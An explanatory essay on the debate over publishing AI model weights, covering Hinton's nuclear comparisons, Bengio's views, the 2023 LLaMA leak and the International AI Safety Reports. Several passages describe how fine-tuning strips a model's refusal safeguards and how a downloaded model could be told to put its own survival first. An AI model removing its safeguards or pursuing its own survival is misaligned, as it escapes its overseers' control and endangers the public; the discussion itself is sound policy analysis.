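# Hinton, Bengio and other safety advocates on the irreversible release of AI model weights

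## What releasing a model's weights means, and what cannot be undone

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the files for their strongest models on machines they control and let the public use the models through an app or website. Others, such as Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, have put model files on the internet for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, treat this as a reason not to publish the most capable models, and other AI safety advocates agree. Supporters of publication reply that it lets far more people study, adapt and check the technology. The dispute matters more as downloadable models catch up with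 closed ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains that an automatic procedure adjusts billions of weights millions of times until the model's output matches the training data. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most of what that money buys is in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the result without paying for the training.

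Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. People use it to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. It works just as well for removing safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

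Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on only ten examples of harmful text can undo its safeguards, according to Bengio. OpenAI hosted that model and could tighten its fine-tuning service afterwards, but a developer has no such control over weights that people have downloaded. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users did this while fine-tuning a model for something else, often without standard tests detecting it. Developers have begun to work on tamper resistance, the degree to which safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights, with mixed results so far.

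### From fully closed to fully open

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully public one, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of most of them. No outsider can use Google's Flamingo. People can use Midjourney v7, an image generator, only through its maker's own interface. Anthropic's Claude 4 also has an API, which lets other people's programs send it requests. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 but keeps the weights, so GPT-5 is still a closed model, like the other three.

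Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight models, meaning the public can download their weights. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, also comes with its training data and code, under a licence that restricts some uses. The most open models have everything published and no restrictions on use.

People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, the term implies that anyone may use, change and redistribute the code with few conditions. Meta's Llama models carry restrictive licences, and Meta has published the code for running them but not for training them, so outsiders can modify a Llama model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This is a serious complaint about transparency, but it doesn't affect whether the release can be reversed, because an open-weight model with a strict licence is as hard to recall as one with no licence.

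Marginal risk, a term used throughout the debate, is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

### Four powers a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, fix it for every user at once, watch how people use it, and cut off a particular user. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer loses all of these options once the public has downloaded the weights. A weaker form of each remains, but it stops only some people.

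Companies often withdraw hosted models. In July 2026, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) that Meta would close its Llama API, a hosted service for outside developers, the next day. In *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026* (2026), the data company Snowflake told customers that it would stop hosting Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 on 10 July. Each company could shut down only its own service. For copies elsewhere, a developer can only ask hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove the file. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. However, a motivated person can still use any copy that somebody saved or reposted.

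When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it replaces the model on its own servers and everyone gets the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but installing it is voluntary. Careful companies probably will install it, but a company that built a product on the old weights and stopped maintaining it probably won't. Someone who values the flaw, say because it offers a way past a safeguard, has good reason to keep the old file. Releasing the weights does let more outsiders examine them and find flaws for the developer to fix in later releases, but those fixes don't change the copies already downloaded.

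The third power is monitoring. A company that hosts a model can look for patterns of abuse in the requests it receives, but it can't see what people do with the weights on their own machines. (For a hospital or law firm with confidential records, that privacy is one of the main attractions of an open-weight model.) Some oversight remains when people use the model through another company or share their changes publicly. Businesses that build applications on open weights can report incidents, and Hugging Face can take down a harmful modified version uploaded to its site.

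The developer of a closed model can cut off a user by closing the account, though the user may come back under another name. With open weights, the developer must rely on the licence instead. Under its Llama licence, Meta may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model and stop using it. Nothing in the model file enforces this. The licence will influence a company that has lawyers and assets and could end up in court, but it will have little effect on an anonymous criminal or a foreign army. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

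### How small the file is

Part of the reason that removal works so poorly is that even a very large model is easy to store. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. In the usual format each takes up 16 bits, or two bytes:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 GB.

Engineers can also round the numbers more coarsely, at some cost in accuracy. NVIDIA, the chip maker, distributes a version of this model with most of the weights cut from 16 bits to 4, which is half a byte:

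405 billion × 0.5 bytes ≈ 203 billion bytes, or about 200 GB.

The actual file is somewhat larger because NVIDIA left some weights at higher precision. Shops sell USB sticks that hold 256 GB or a terabyte, so a model of this size fits on one, as Bengio's 2025 report says. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the full version would take a little under two hours to copy, and the compressed one less than half an hour.

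Running the model is harder than storing it. The developer website Collabnix lists the same sizes, 810 GB and 203 GB, as the graphics memory needed just to load the weights, far more than an ordinary home computer has. This limits what amateurs can do with the largest models unless they can rent computing power by the hour. Smaller models need far less memory.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-documented case of weights that spread against the developer's wishes is Meta's first LLaMA model. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced it in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted a torrent link to the full set on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, and no central site holds it. VICE's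 *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, but acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

Users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta tried to contain the spread by filing takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one public request, the *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project containing a script for downloading the weights. Other users had already copied the project many times, and Meta alleged that all or most of those copies also infringed its rights. GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories.

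This was a success by the standards of copyright enforcement, but it did nothing about the torrents, which no company could take down. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, had reported in the days after the leak that the model was easy to get through a variety of torrents. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model was available to anyone in the world without monitoring. They added that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

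The senators' letter describes how researchers at Stanford University built a chatbot called Alpaca on top of LLaMA, put it online, and took it down when it gave false and troubling answers. They could take it down because they were hosting it, but the LLaMA weights remained in circulation.

The letter contains much less about harm. Its examples of what people had already done with LLaMA were Alpaca's bad answers and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. It mentions fraud and spam only as uses that were easy to imagine. Meta did not conclude that it should have controlled the weights more tightly. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses. The episode is good evidence that nobody can recall weights, but it does little to show that losing control of them did serious damage, at least with a 2023 model.

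It also matters for staged release, the practice of giving access to progressively larger groups before, or instead of, publishing the weights. Meta had started with a small, vetted group but gave its members the weights, so it took only one person to make the release public. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Either would have let researchers work with the model while Meta kept all four powers.

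A developer can recall a closed model only while its weights remain secure. If they are stolen, the loss is as irreversible as an open release. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would have the strongest models rather than the second strongest, and would not be restrained, as a company is, by concern for reputation, law or customers.

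### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

The release of a model's weights is permanent once other people hold copies. Whether its harms are also permanent depends on the harm and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

Defences can improve after a release. If a published model is good at finding security flaws in software, the software's owners can patch them, perhaps with the help of the same model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which makes a model's advice on pathogens harder to act on. Bengio notes that the risk from AI can fall over time as defences improve, but can also rise, sometimes rapidly, as adversaries get more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of these defences work, so their effectiveness against AI is uncertain.

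Models also go out of date, which reduces the risk from old releases but doesn't remove it. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was the largest model Meta had published, and less than two years later Snowflake was telling customers to move to something else. An attacker who has a better model has little reason to use an old one, so the marginal risk of the old release shrinks even though every copy still exists. But people can make an old model considerably more capable through fine-tuning and other cheap measures, without repeating the original training. And a model that could help a novice through a dangerous procedure when it came out can still do so ten years later, unless someone has blocked the procedure in some other way.

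Later defences cannot repair every harm. Better vaccines would not help people who had already died in an outbreak. Several studies that Bengio cites link the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who never consented. Sites can get better at detecting such images, but nobody can recall the ones already in circulation or the weights used to make them.

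Much therefore depends on whether defences arrive before anyone does serious damage with a model. If they do, the publisher may never regret being unable to recall the weights, but if they arrive later, it will have had no way to stop the misuse in the meantime. The publisher has to judge which is more likely before it releases the weights.

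## Hinton's comparison of model weights to nuclear material

Hinton, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, left Google in the spring of 2023, partly to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has objected to open models ever since. He often calls them "open source" where "open-weight" would be more accurate. He worries that someone can take the weights of a large model, which another organisation paid to train, and fine-tune them to do harm. He has mostly made this case briefly, in talks and interviews, and his nuclear comparison has changed over time.

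### From "crazies" to fissile material

In May 2023, after a lecture at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Hinton said the danger of open source was that it "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, he thought it might be better for a few big companies, preferably in several countries, to develop the technology and learn to control it at the same time. The same article quotes Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a software developer who works with open models and welcomes the wider access that worried Hinton, because she wants to "lower the barrier to entry for experimentation".

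Hinton was comparing open-source AI to open-source nuclear weapons by about the start of November 2023. Yann LeCun, who worked for Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had asked on X whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," and added that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, so it should all be OK. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reproduces the exchange.

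LeCun answered that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he didn't see how the analogy was relevant. He had a point, because a bigger bomb protects a city from a smaller one only by threatening revenge, whereas a better model can find the flaws in a company's software before an attacker does. So it could matter that defenders have the stronger models. LeCun also argues that current systems are far from human-level intelligence, and on that view a published model is nothing like a weapon of mass destruction. But his reply about what AI is designed for didn't address Hinton's worry about what people can turn it into.

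On 9 February 2024 Hinton told a Vector Institute conference in Toronto that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. He said bad actors could then fine-tune them "for all sorts of bad things". Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he urged regulators to concentrate on closing off the source code of large language models. (Fine-tuning requires the weights, so the code alone would be of little use to a criminal.) He proposed this instead of slowing AI down, which he thought was no longer feasible because there was too much money in speeding it up. For that reason he had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, though Bengio had.

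Hinton called the release of weights "crazy" in an August 2024 keynote at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and said that "cyber criminals grab those weights and fine-tune it". Buntz (2024), in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, explains that a large language model can cost over $100 million, far more than most criminal groups could spend on research and development.

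He used the same word on 6 December 2024 in Stockholm, where he was due to receive the Nobel Prize in Physics. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says people are now releasing the weights of large models, "which I think is crazy". He had just described two dangers, cyber-attacks and viruses designed with the help of AI, and he thought one crazy person would soon be able to cause "endless chaos". His evidence was weak. He said phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing information such as passwords, had risen 1,200% in a year, probably largely because of language models. Even if he was right about the cause, the figure doesn't separate criminals who used open-weight models from those who used closed ones.

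In Jaimungal's podcast interview *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation* (18 January 2025), Hinton compared open-sourcing a powerful model to giving everyone access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb.

Hinton kept up the objection afterwards. *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research* (2025), a summary by the news aggregator Techmeme of his April interview with CBS Mornings, includes the sharing of weights among his worries. In August 2026 he returned to Ai4, where he appeared on stage with the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Ng defended open-weight models, but Hinton's reported remarks were about regulation in general.

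### A weapon on sale and a scarce ingredient

In his reply to LeCun and his Radio Shack remark, Hinton compares the model to a finished nuclear weapon that anyone can buy in a shop, but in his interview with Jaimungal he compares it to the scarce ingredient, which somebody still has to build into a weapon.

The weapon comparison is easy to attack. Nobody can destroy a city just by downloading a language model, and a finished weapon would not need the fine-tuning that Hinton mentioned immediately afterwards. Hinton himself gave the best reply to it in an interview with Bloomberg TV on 31 October 2025, reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025). He was unsure whether he would stop the development of AI if he could go back in time. He said AI is "not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things", because it can do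 tremendous good in health care and education. He was talking about AI in general, but people can use open-weight models for those purposes too.

The ingredient comparison contains an actual argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Training a highly capable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few criminals or terrorists can raise.
2. Fine-tuning a finished model for a harmful purpose costs a small fraction of that.
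3. The cost of training is the main thing that keeps these people from doing serious harm with such a model.
4. Publishing the weights gives them the finished model for nothing.

Conclusion: publishing the weights of a highly capable model removes the main obstacle for bad actors.

The first and fourth premises probably hold for today's largest models. The second holds for removing refusals, since ten examples were enough to undo GPT-3.5's safeguards. Teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks may cost far more, so the argument is strongest for models that already have the skill but are trained to refuse.

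Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. A criminal who can't afford to train a model may still be able to misuse a closed one by disguising the purpose of a request, though the company may notice and close the account. How much open weights help also depends on who the bad actor is. A large state can pay for its own training. A lone "crazy" may have neither the hardware nor the skill to get much out of a very large model, even when the file is free. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight releases can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors, who differ from the lone individual in Hinton's examples. The people who gain most are probably in between, such as a criminal gang that can rent computers and hire a competent engineer but could never spend $100 million on training.

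### How well the ingredient comparison holds

Fissile material is a physical substance, so the uranium in one bomb can't also be in another, inspectors can weigh a stockpile, and governments can sometimes take dangerous material out of circulation. In 1994, for example, the United States removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a warehouse in Kazakhstan and flew it out with that country's agreement. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, so a mistake with them is harder to correct than a mistake with uranium. Any control has to come before publication, which strengthens Hinton's case for caution. However, the ease of copying also makes the history of nuclear control a less encouraging precedent, because much of that control consists of guarding and counting material.

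Benign uses weaken this comparison less than the Radio Shack one, because uranium has benign uses too. Power stations run on it, under strict rules about who may hold it and in what form. But far more people want model weights than want uranium. Small companies want models they can adapt to their own data without paying for a closed service. Outside researchers want to examine models, and Hinton gave one reason in his Nobel interview. He said you can freeze a model's weights and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently when they realise that someone is measuring them. Researchers can more easily be sure that the weights are frozen if they hold a copy. A ban on publishing weights would therefore deprive the public of more than controls on uranium do. The loss would be much smaller if the ban covered only the most capable models, since somebody who wants to summarise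 medical notes could probably manage with an older one.

Hinton's comparison fits defensive uses less well, because bomb material in private hands doesn't protect anyone from a bomb. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) reports on a July 2026 industry letter supporting such models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models strengthen cybersecurity. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, so it has an interest in their spread, but the claim is plausible. A bank can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software without showing the code to an outside company. But this doesn't show that defenders need the weights to be public. A developer could give banks and hospitals early access to a closed model, and they would have a head start over attackers that they don't get when everyone downloads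 the model on the same day.

Li proposed a rival nuclear comparison at Ai4 in 2026. According to Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, she pointed out that physicists generally publish their science openly while governments tightly control materials such as uranium. She was arguing against the idea that AI must be either open or closed, and she did not say where weights belong. But her distinction seems to help Hinton's case more than it hurts it. A paper explaining how to train a model is like published physics, because the reader still needs money and machines to act on it. Weights are closer to enriched uranium, because someone has already spent the money to produce them.

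The same distinction suggests a middle course of publishing models that lack the dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes weights itself, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that release is irreversible and carries real misuse risks, but it calls safe open-weight models public goods. The company is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If they can, a developer could publish a model comparable to reactor fuel, which needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. The analogy would hold only if restoring the missing abilities by fine-tuning were also slow and expensive.

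Once model weights are released, the obstacles left for a bad actor depend on the kind of attack. Fissile material is much of the difficulty in building a nuclear bomb, though the builder still needs a working design and skilled people. For an engineered virus, a model can supply advice and perhaps a design, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and many attempts would fail at that stage. Comparing weights to fissile material therefore overstates the danger in this case, unless models become good enough at coaching novices that the laboratory work is no longer much of an obstacle. Hinton's third premise is most convincing for cyber-attacks, where fewer obstacles remain because the model can write the malicious code or phishing message itself. But defenders also get the most help from the same models against cyber-attacks, and the harm is usually easier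 to repair than that of an epidemic.

The comparison is weakest on whether model weights will stay scarce. A country that enriches uranium has strong reasons to keep it, but AI companies often give their weights away, and one company's release can end the scarcity for everyone. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, notes that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is closing the capability gap with the United States. The best open models are already less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an American company that withholds its weights may only be delaying criminals' access to an equivalent model. Hinton's own remarks in Toronto also suggest that the scarcity will not last. If there is too much money in AI for anyone to slow it down, other developers will keep reaching the same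 level, and some of them will publish their weights. This is a serious objection to relying on one company's restraint or one country's law. An agreement among all the countries whose companies can train such models would be less vulnerable to it, but much harder to reach.

### "Too late now"

Hinton admits that it is "too late now" for the models already released. His argument implies this, because nobody can make their weights scarce again. A ban on further releases would therefore not prevent the harms those models already make possible.

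A ban could still cover future models, and its value would depend on the marginal risk of each one. If that risk is small, as with a slightly better writing assistant, a ban would give up the benefits of openness while preventing almost no harm. If a new model can help an amateur carry out an attack that no published model could help with, keeping its weights private would preserve most of the obstacle that Hinton cares about, at least until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Defenders could use that time to prepare.

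Such a ban would also be easier to enforce than a recall. Nobody can police everyone who might hold a copy of Llama, but only a limited number of organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and regulators can find most of them. The high training cost in Hinton's first premise therefore helps regulators too. This advantage will shrink as better chips and methods make any given level of capability cheaper to reach, because more organisations will be able to train a dangerous model.

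## Bengio's position and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio, like Hinton, opposes publishing the weights of models that could cause a catastrophe. He has explained his reasons at greater length, and much of his writing is about who should decide whether to publish. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose findings are distinct from his opinions. The first edition, published in 2025, has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair, which the 2026 edition softens to "does not necessarily represent". Neither edition recommends policies. Hinton was one of more than twenty senior advisers to each, but companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, also reviewed both. Because Bengio had ultimate responsibility for both editions, any agreement between them and his views is not fully independent support for his position.

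### Why a supporter of open source makes an exception

Bengio has long supported open source and still thinks it is usually right. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 essay, he wrote that it had brought great progress. He thought publishing AI systems might be good for safety on balance at the time, because academics could study them and they did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said his own research group was using the leading open models. LawZero, the non-profit he founded that year to build safer AI, plans to fine-tune open-weight models to make them more honest, according to a summary of his 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

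Bengio's argument for this exception starts with whether freely shared knowledge is always good for the world, a question he called "painful for me". He asked readers whether they would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that anyone who found the answer obvious should think twice about publishing the code and weights of an AI that matches human abilities.

This comparison is in one respect better than Hinton's with fissile material, because a sequence, like weights, is information. But the answer is less obvious than Bengio suggests. In 2005 scientists published the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, partly to help others prepare for the next pandemic. A sequence is also useful mainly to specialists, whereas millions of people have ordinary uses for a language model. The comparison makes it plausible that some models will be too dangerous to publish,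 but it doesn't show how to recognise them.

Bengio accepts that people can misuse closed models too, but he thinks attacks on open ones are much easier to find. In his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum on AI risk, he gave the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose safety protections cost a few hundred dollars to remove.

Hinton's case against open weights is mostly about criminals and "crazies". Bengio also worries that people will lose control of the AI itself. He told the Senate forum that public access to a very advanced model would make it easier and cheaper to create an uncontrollable AI by accident. Somebody might also create one on purpose. A few AI researchers have said publicly that they would like AI to replace humanity, and a person with the weights could instruct a model to put its own survival first.

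LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts what is true without having goals of its own. Its first planned use is as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the harmful ones. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that somebody who wanted humanity replaced could just remove the guardrail. Even if Scientist AI works as he hopes, it would protect people from an open-weight model only if whoever runs the model chose to use it.

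Bengio rejects the common argument that if everybody had a powerful AI, the good ones would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. He says that an owner's good intentions don't guarantee that the AI will behave well, and that a minority of bad AIs could still win by choosing a form of attack that favours the attacker. His example is a biological weapon, which someone can develop in secret and release all at once while the defenders are still looking for a cure. He adds that human armies have mostly avoided such weapons for fear of infecting their own side, which would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity. His argument is good for pathogens but weaker for cyber-attacks, where defenders get more help from the same models.

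Bengio has become more worried about present models. In the 2025 talk, he said the very powerful models he had in mind were not yet out. A year later, he warned about the hacking abilities of models that companies had already built.

### Who should decide

In the Senate statement, Bengio wrote that the decision to open-source a powerful frontier model should belong to "a regulator and not the CEO of a company". The regulator could approve a release, but the developer of a potentially dangerous model would first have to show with scientific evidence that it was safe enough, as a drug company must with a new medicine.

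The drug comparison fits closed models better than open-weight ones. If a medicine turns out to be harmful, the regulator can order it off the market. A regulator that wrongly approved the release of a model's weights could stop the developer from distributing them but could not get the copies back. Testing before release would therefore have to be much more reliable than a drug trial, but AI testing is much less mature than drug testing.

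Bengio made his own nuclear comparison in the same statement. "Governments know where uranium is," he wrote, and he thought they should also know where the most advanced models are and what people are doing with them. Unlike Hinton's comparison, which is about how hard the dangerous material is to get, Bengio's is about keeping track of it. He wanted developers to register models trained with very large amounts of computing power and to give them an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. Publishing the weights would defeat both measures, because the model would be on countless unlisted machines. Limits on advanced chips wouldn't help much either because, as he pointed out in 2024, using or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and doesn't require the latest hardware.

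Bengio doesn't think secrecy is safe by itself. He told the Senate forum that a single closed AI far ahead of all others would also be dangerous, because an authoritarian government might seize it, or its developer might leak it or lose control of it, and nobody else would have anything comparable to defend themselves with. He proposed several government-funded, non-profit frontier laboratories in different democracies, which would share information. If one laboratory's AI went wrong, the others could help contain it. Each additional laboratory with a powerful model would also give thieves another place to steal it from, a drawback he didn't discuss there. In the 2024 essay he also suggested that companies should have to put outsiders on their boards, and that trusted researchers could examine a system's code under technical controls that stop them from taking it.

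In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos to a small group of American technology companies instead of releasing it generally. The model was unusually good at finding unknown security flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these companies to secure their systems first. Bengio objected, although this was roughly what opponents of open release had been asking for. As Nolan reported for Fortune in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (2026), he said it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and asked about all the companies and countries without access. The Bank of England was pressing Anthropic to let British banks use the model. Bengio wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions.

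In the same interview, he warned that open Chinese models could ultimately be more dangerous than Mythos because anyone could download them and remove the safeguards. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, and thought this gap did little to reduce the risk. He objected to Anthropic choosing who got a powerful model, but was even more worried about everyone getting one. The two concerns are consistent because in both cases a private company makes the decision and the rest of the world has to bear the consequences.

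They do conflict in practice. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than humans losing control of it, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent the latter. In the 2025 talk, he had listed the sharing of power among the benefits of open weights. Someone who agrees with him about the danger of concentrated power could reasonably conclude that more companies should publish their weights. Bengio instead wants institutions to share the power. He told 80,000 Hours that a group of countries could start by deciding together how to use advanced AI, and the summary adds that they would promise not to dominate others with it. When he calls advanced AI a "global public good", he means that countries should govern it together, not that everyone should be able to download it.

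Those institutions mostly don't exist yet. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP report from September, Bengio calls for treaties and democratic safeguards and describes AI as an international challenge "a bit like nuclear weapons". The same week, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Canada and Germany gave LawZero CAN$300 million, which brings it closer to the publicly funded laboratories Bengio proposed in 2023, but training a frontier model his way would cost billions. For now, a company with a dangerous model must usually either publish the weights or control access itself, and Bengio objects to both options.

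A treaty would also have to include China, he told Fortune. In the 2024 essay he admitted that compliance would be hard to check, because software is easy to change and hide. A treaty against publishing weights should still be easier to check than one against training models in secret, since everyone can see a public release. But inspectors would learn of the violation only when people were already downloading the file, so such a treaty could work only by deterring governments and companies in advance.

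### What the 2025 report found

The 2025 International AI Safety Report added open-weight models as a new topic after the interim report of May 2024. It agrees with Bengio that once the public can download a model's weights, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies. It does not conclude from this that developers should keep weights private. It states that there is no single correct answer and predicts that governments will reach different conclusions depending on their priorities and the model in question.

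The report also discusses the benefits of releasing model weights at length. Google spent an estimated $191 million on computing power alone to train its Gemini model, so most universities, small companies and even states can get a model like that only if someone publishes one. The report cites an estimate that about €1 billion invested in open-source software in the European Union in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion, and suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar effect. That estimate applies best to models under a true open-source licence.

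According to the report, experts broadly agreed that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, which the report's evidence shows can vary widely. In early experiments with chatbots from 2023, volunteers with a chatbot and the internet found information about biological weapons at about the same rate as volunteers with the internet alone, so publishing such a model would have added little biological risk. By contrast, sexual abuse images increased significantly after the release of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

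The difference makes sense because information about pathogens was already online, and finding it is only an early step towards making a weapon. An image generator produces the harmful picture itself, with no laboratory work needed. Researchers can run an experiment with volunteers before a developer publishes a model, but the rise in abusive images became measurable only when the generators were already in use and could no longer be withdrawn.

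The chatbot result also covers only one year's models and only finding information. It doesn't show how much a later model would help someone already in a laboratory who needed advice on a failed experiment.

### The boiling frog

The experts supported judging releases by their marginal risk, but they warned of a "boiling frog" scenario. Several releases could each add a little risk until someone publishes an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing how much the risk has grown.

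A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a regulator approves any model that raises the yearly risk of some attack by no more than 10% over the level that existing models already pose. If every release uses up the full allowance, the risk after ten releases is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original level,

and after twenty it is about 6.7 times, although the regulator has followed its rule every time. The experts' remedy is to settle on a tolerable level of risk beforehand and compare each release with that as well as with the previous one.

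Irreversibility makes the problem worse. If the total risk from closed models became too high, a regulator could order companies to withdraw some of them. Open-weight models stay in circulation, so each one becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. A developer can then truthfully argue that its new model adds little risk to what is already available, even if the earlier models should not have been released. Total risk can still fall if defences improve, and the experts wrote that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models advance. But a regulator that relied on this would be taking the risk that defences fall behind new releases.

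### Does openness spread power?

The 2025 report also discusses whether open weights spread power, and its experts were unsure. They thought open weights probably increase competition among companies that build applications, since these companies can use a strong model without paying to train it. Among companies that train the models, open weights could either increase or reduce competition. If a large company publishes its weights, its model may become the industry standard. The company can then use outsiders' improvements without paying for them and hire people who already know its technology.

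This supports the argument in Bengio's 2024 essay that the growing cost of training would leave very few organisations able to build the most advanced systems, whether or not they released the weights. If he is right, users of open models gain independence in how they use AI but still depend on a few companies for the next model. That independence is valuable to a small business or a hospital, but it is much less than democratic control.

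### What changed in 2026

Bengio and colleagues kept the passage about "wholesale rollback" almost unchanged. The 2025 report had also described releasing a potentially dangerous model as "generally not reversible". In 2026, they wrote more firmly in their key findings that "open-weight model releases are irreversible". The change in wording did not reflect a new discovery, since the copies were just as hard to recall in 2025.

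The bigger change was that open models had become more capable. The estimate that they trail closed models by less than a year is based on prominent benchmarks, but the chart's caption gives the gap as approximately one year. The chart uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.

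Because the gap is so short, the dangers of today's closed models roughly indicate the dangers of models that people will soon be able to download. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The reassuring result about 2023 chatbots is therefore a poor guide to newer models. If open models are about a year behind, some with similar abilities should have appeared in 2026, with safeguards that a user can remove. This inference is uncertain, because the tests failed to rule out a danger but did not confirm one, and because open models may be further behind in biology than a general index suggests, especially if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data.

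Bengio and colleagues were also more cautious about marginal risk. They called it one approach and said it was complex in practice, because it is hard to estimate what people will do with a model after its release. They repeated the warning that small increases in risk can add up. Their discussion of open weights does not cover market concentration, perhaps because the 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most advanced AI.

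The International AI Safety Report has a rule against policy recommendations, but it comes close to making one. It says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that the evaluation should go beyond the usual tests for closed models to account for what bad actors can do by fine-tuning. This standard is much weaker than Bengio's. A developer could meet it by testing its own model and deciding for itself to publish, whereas Bengio would require it to convince a regulator first.

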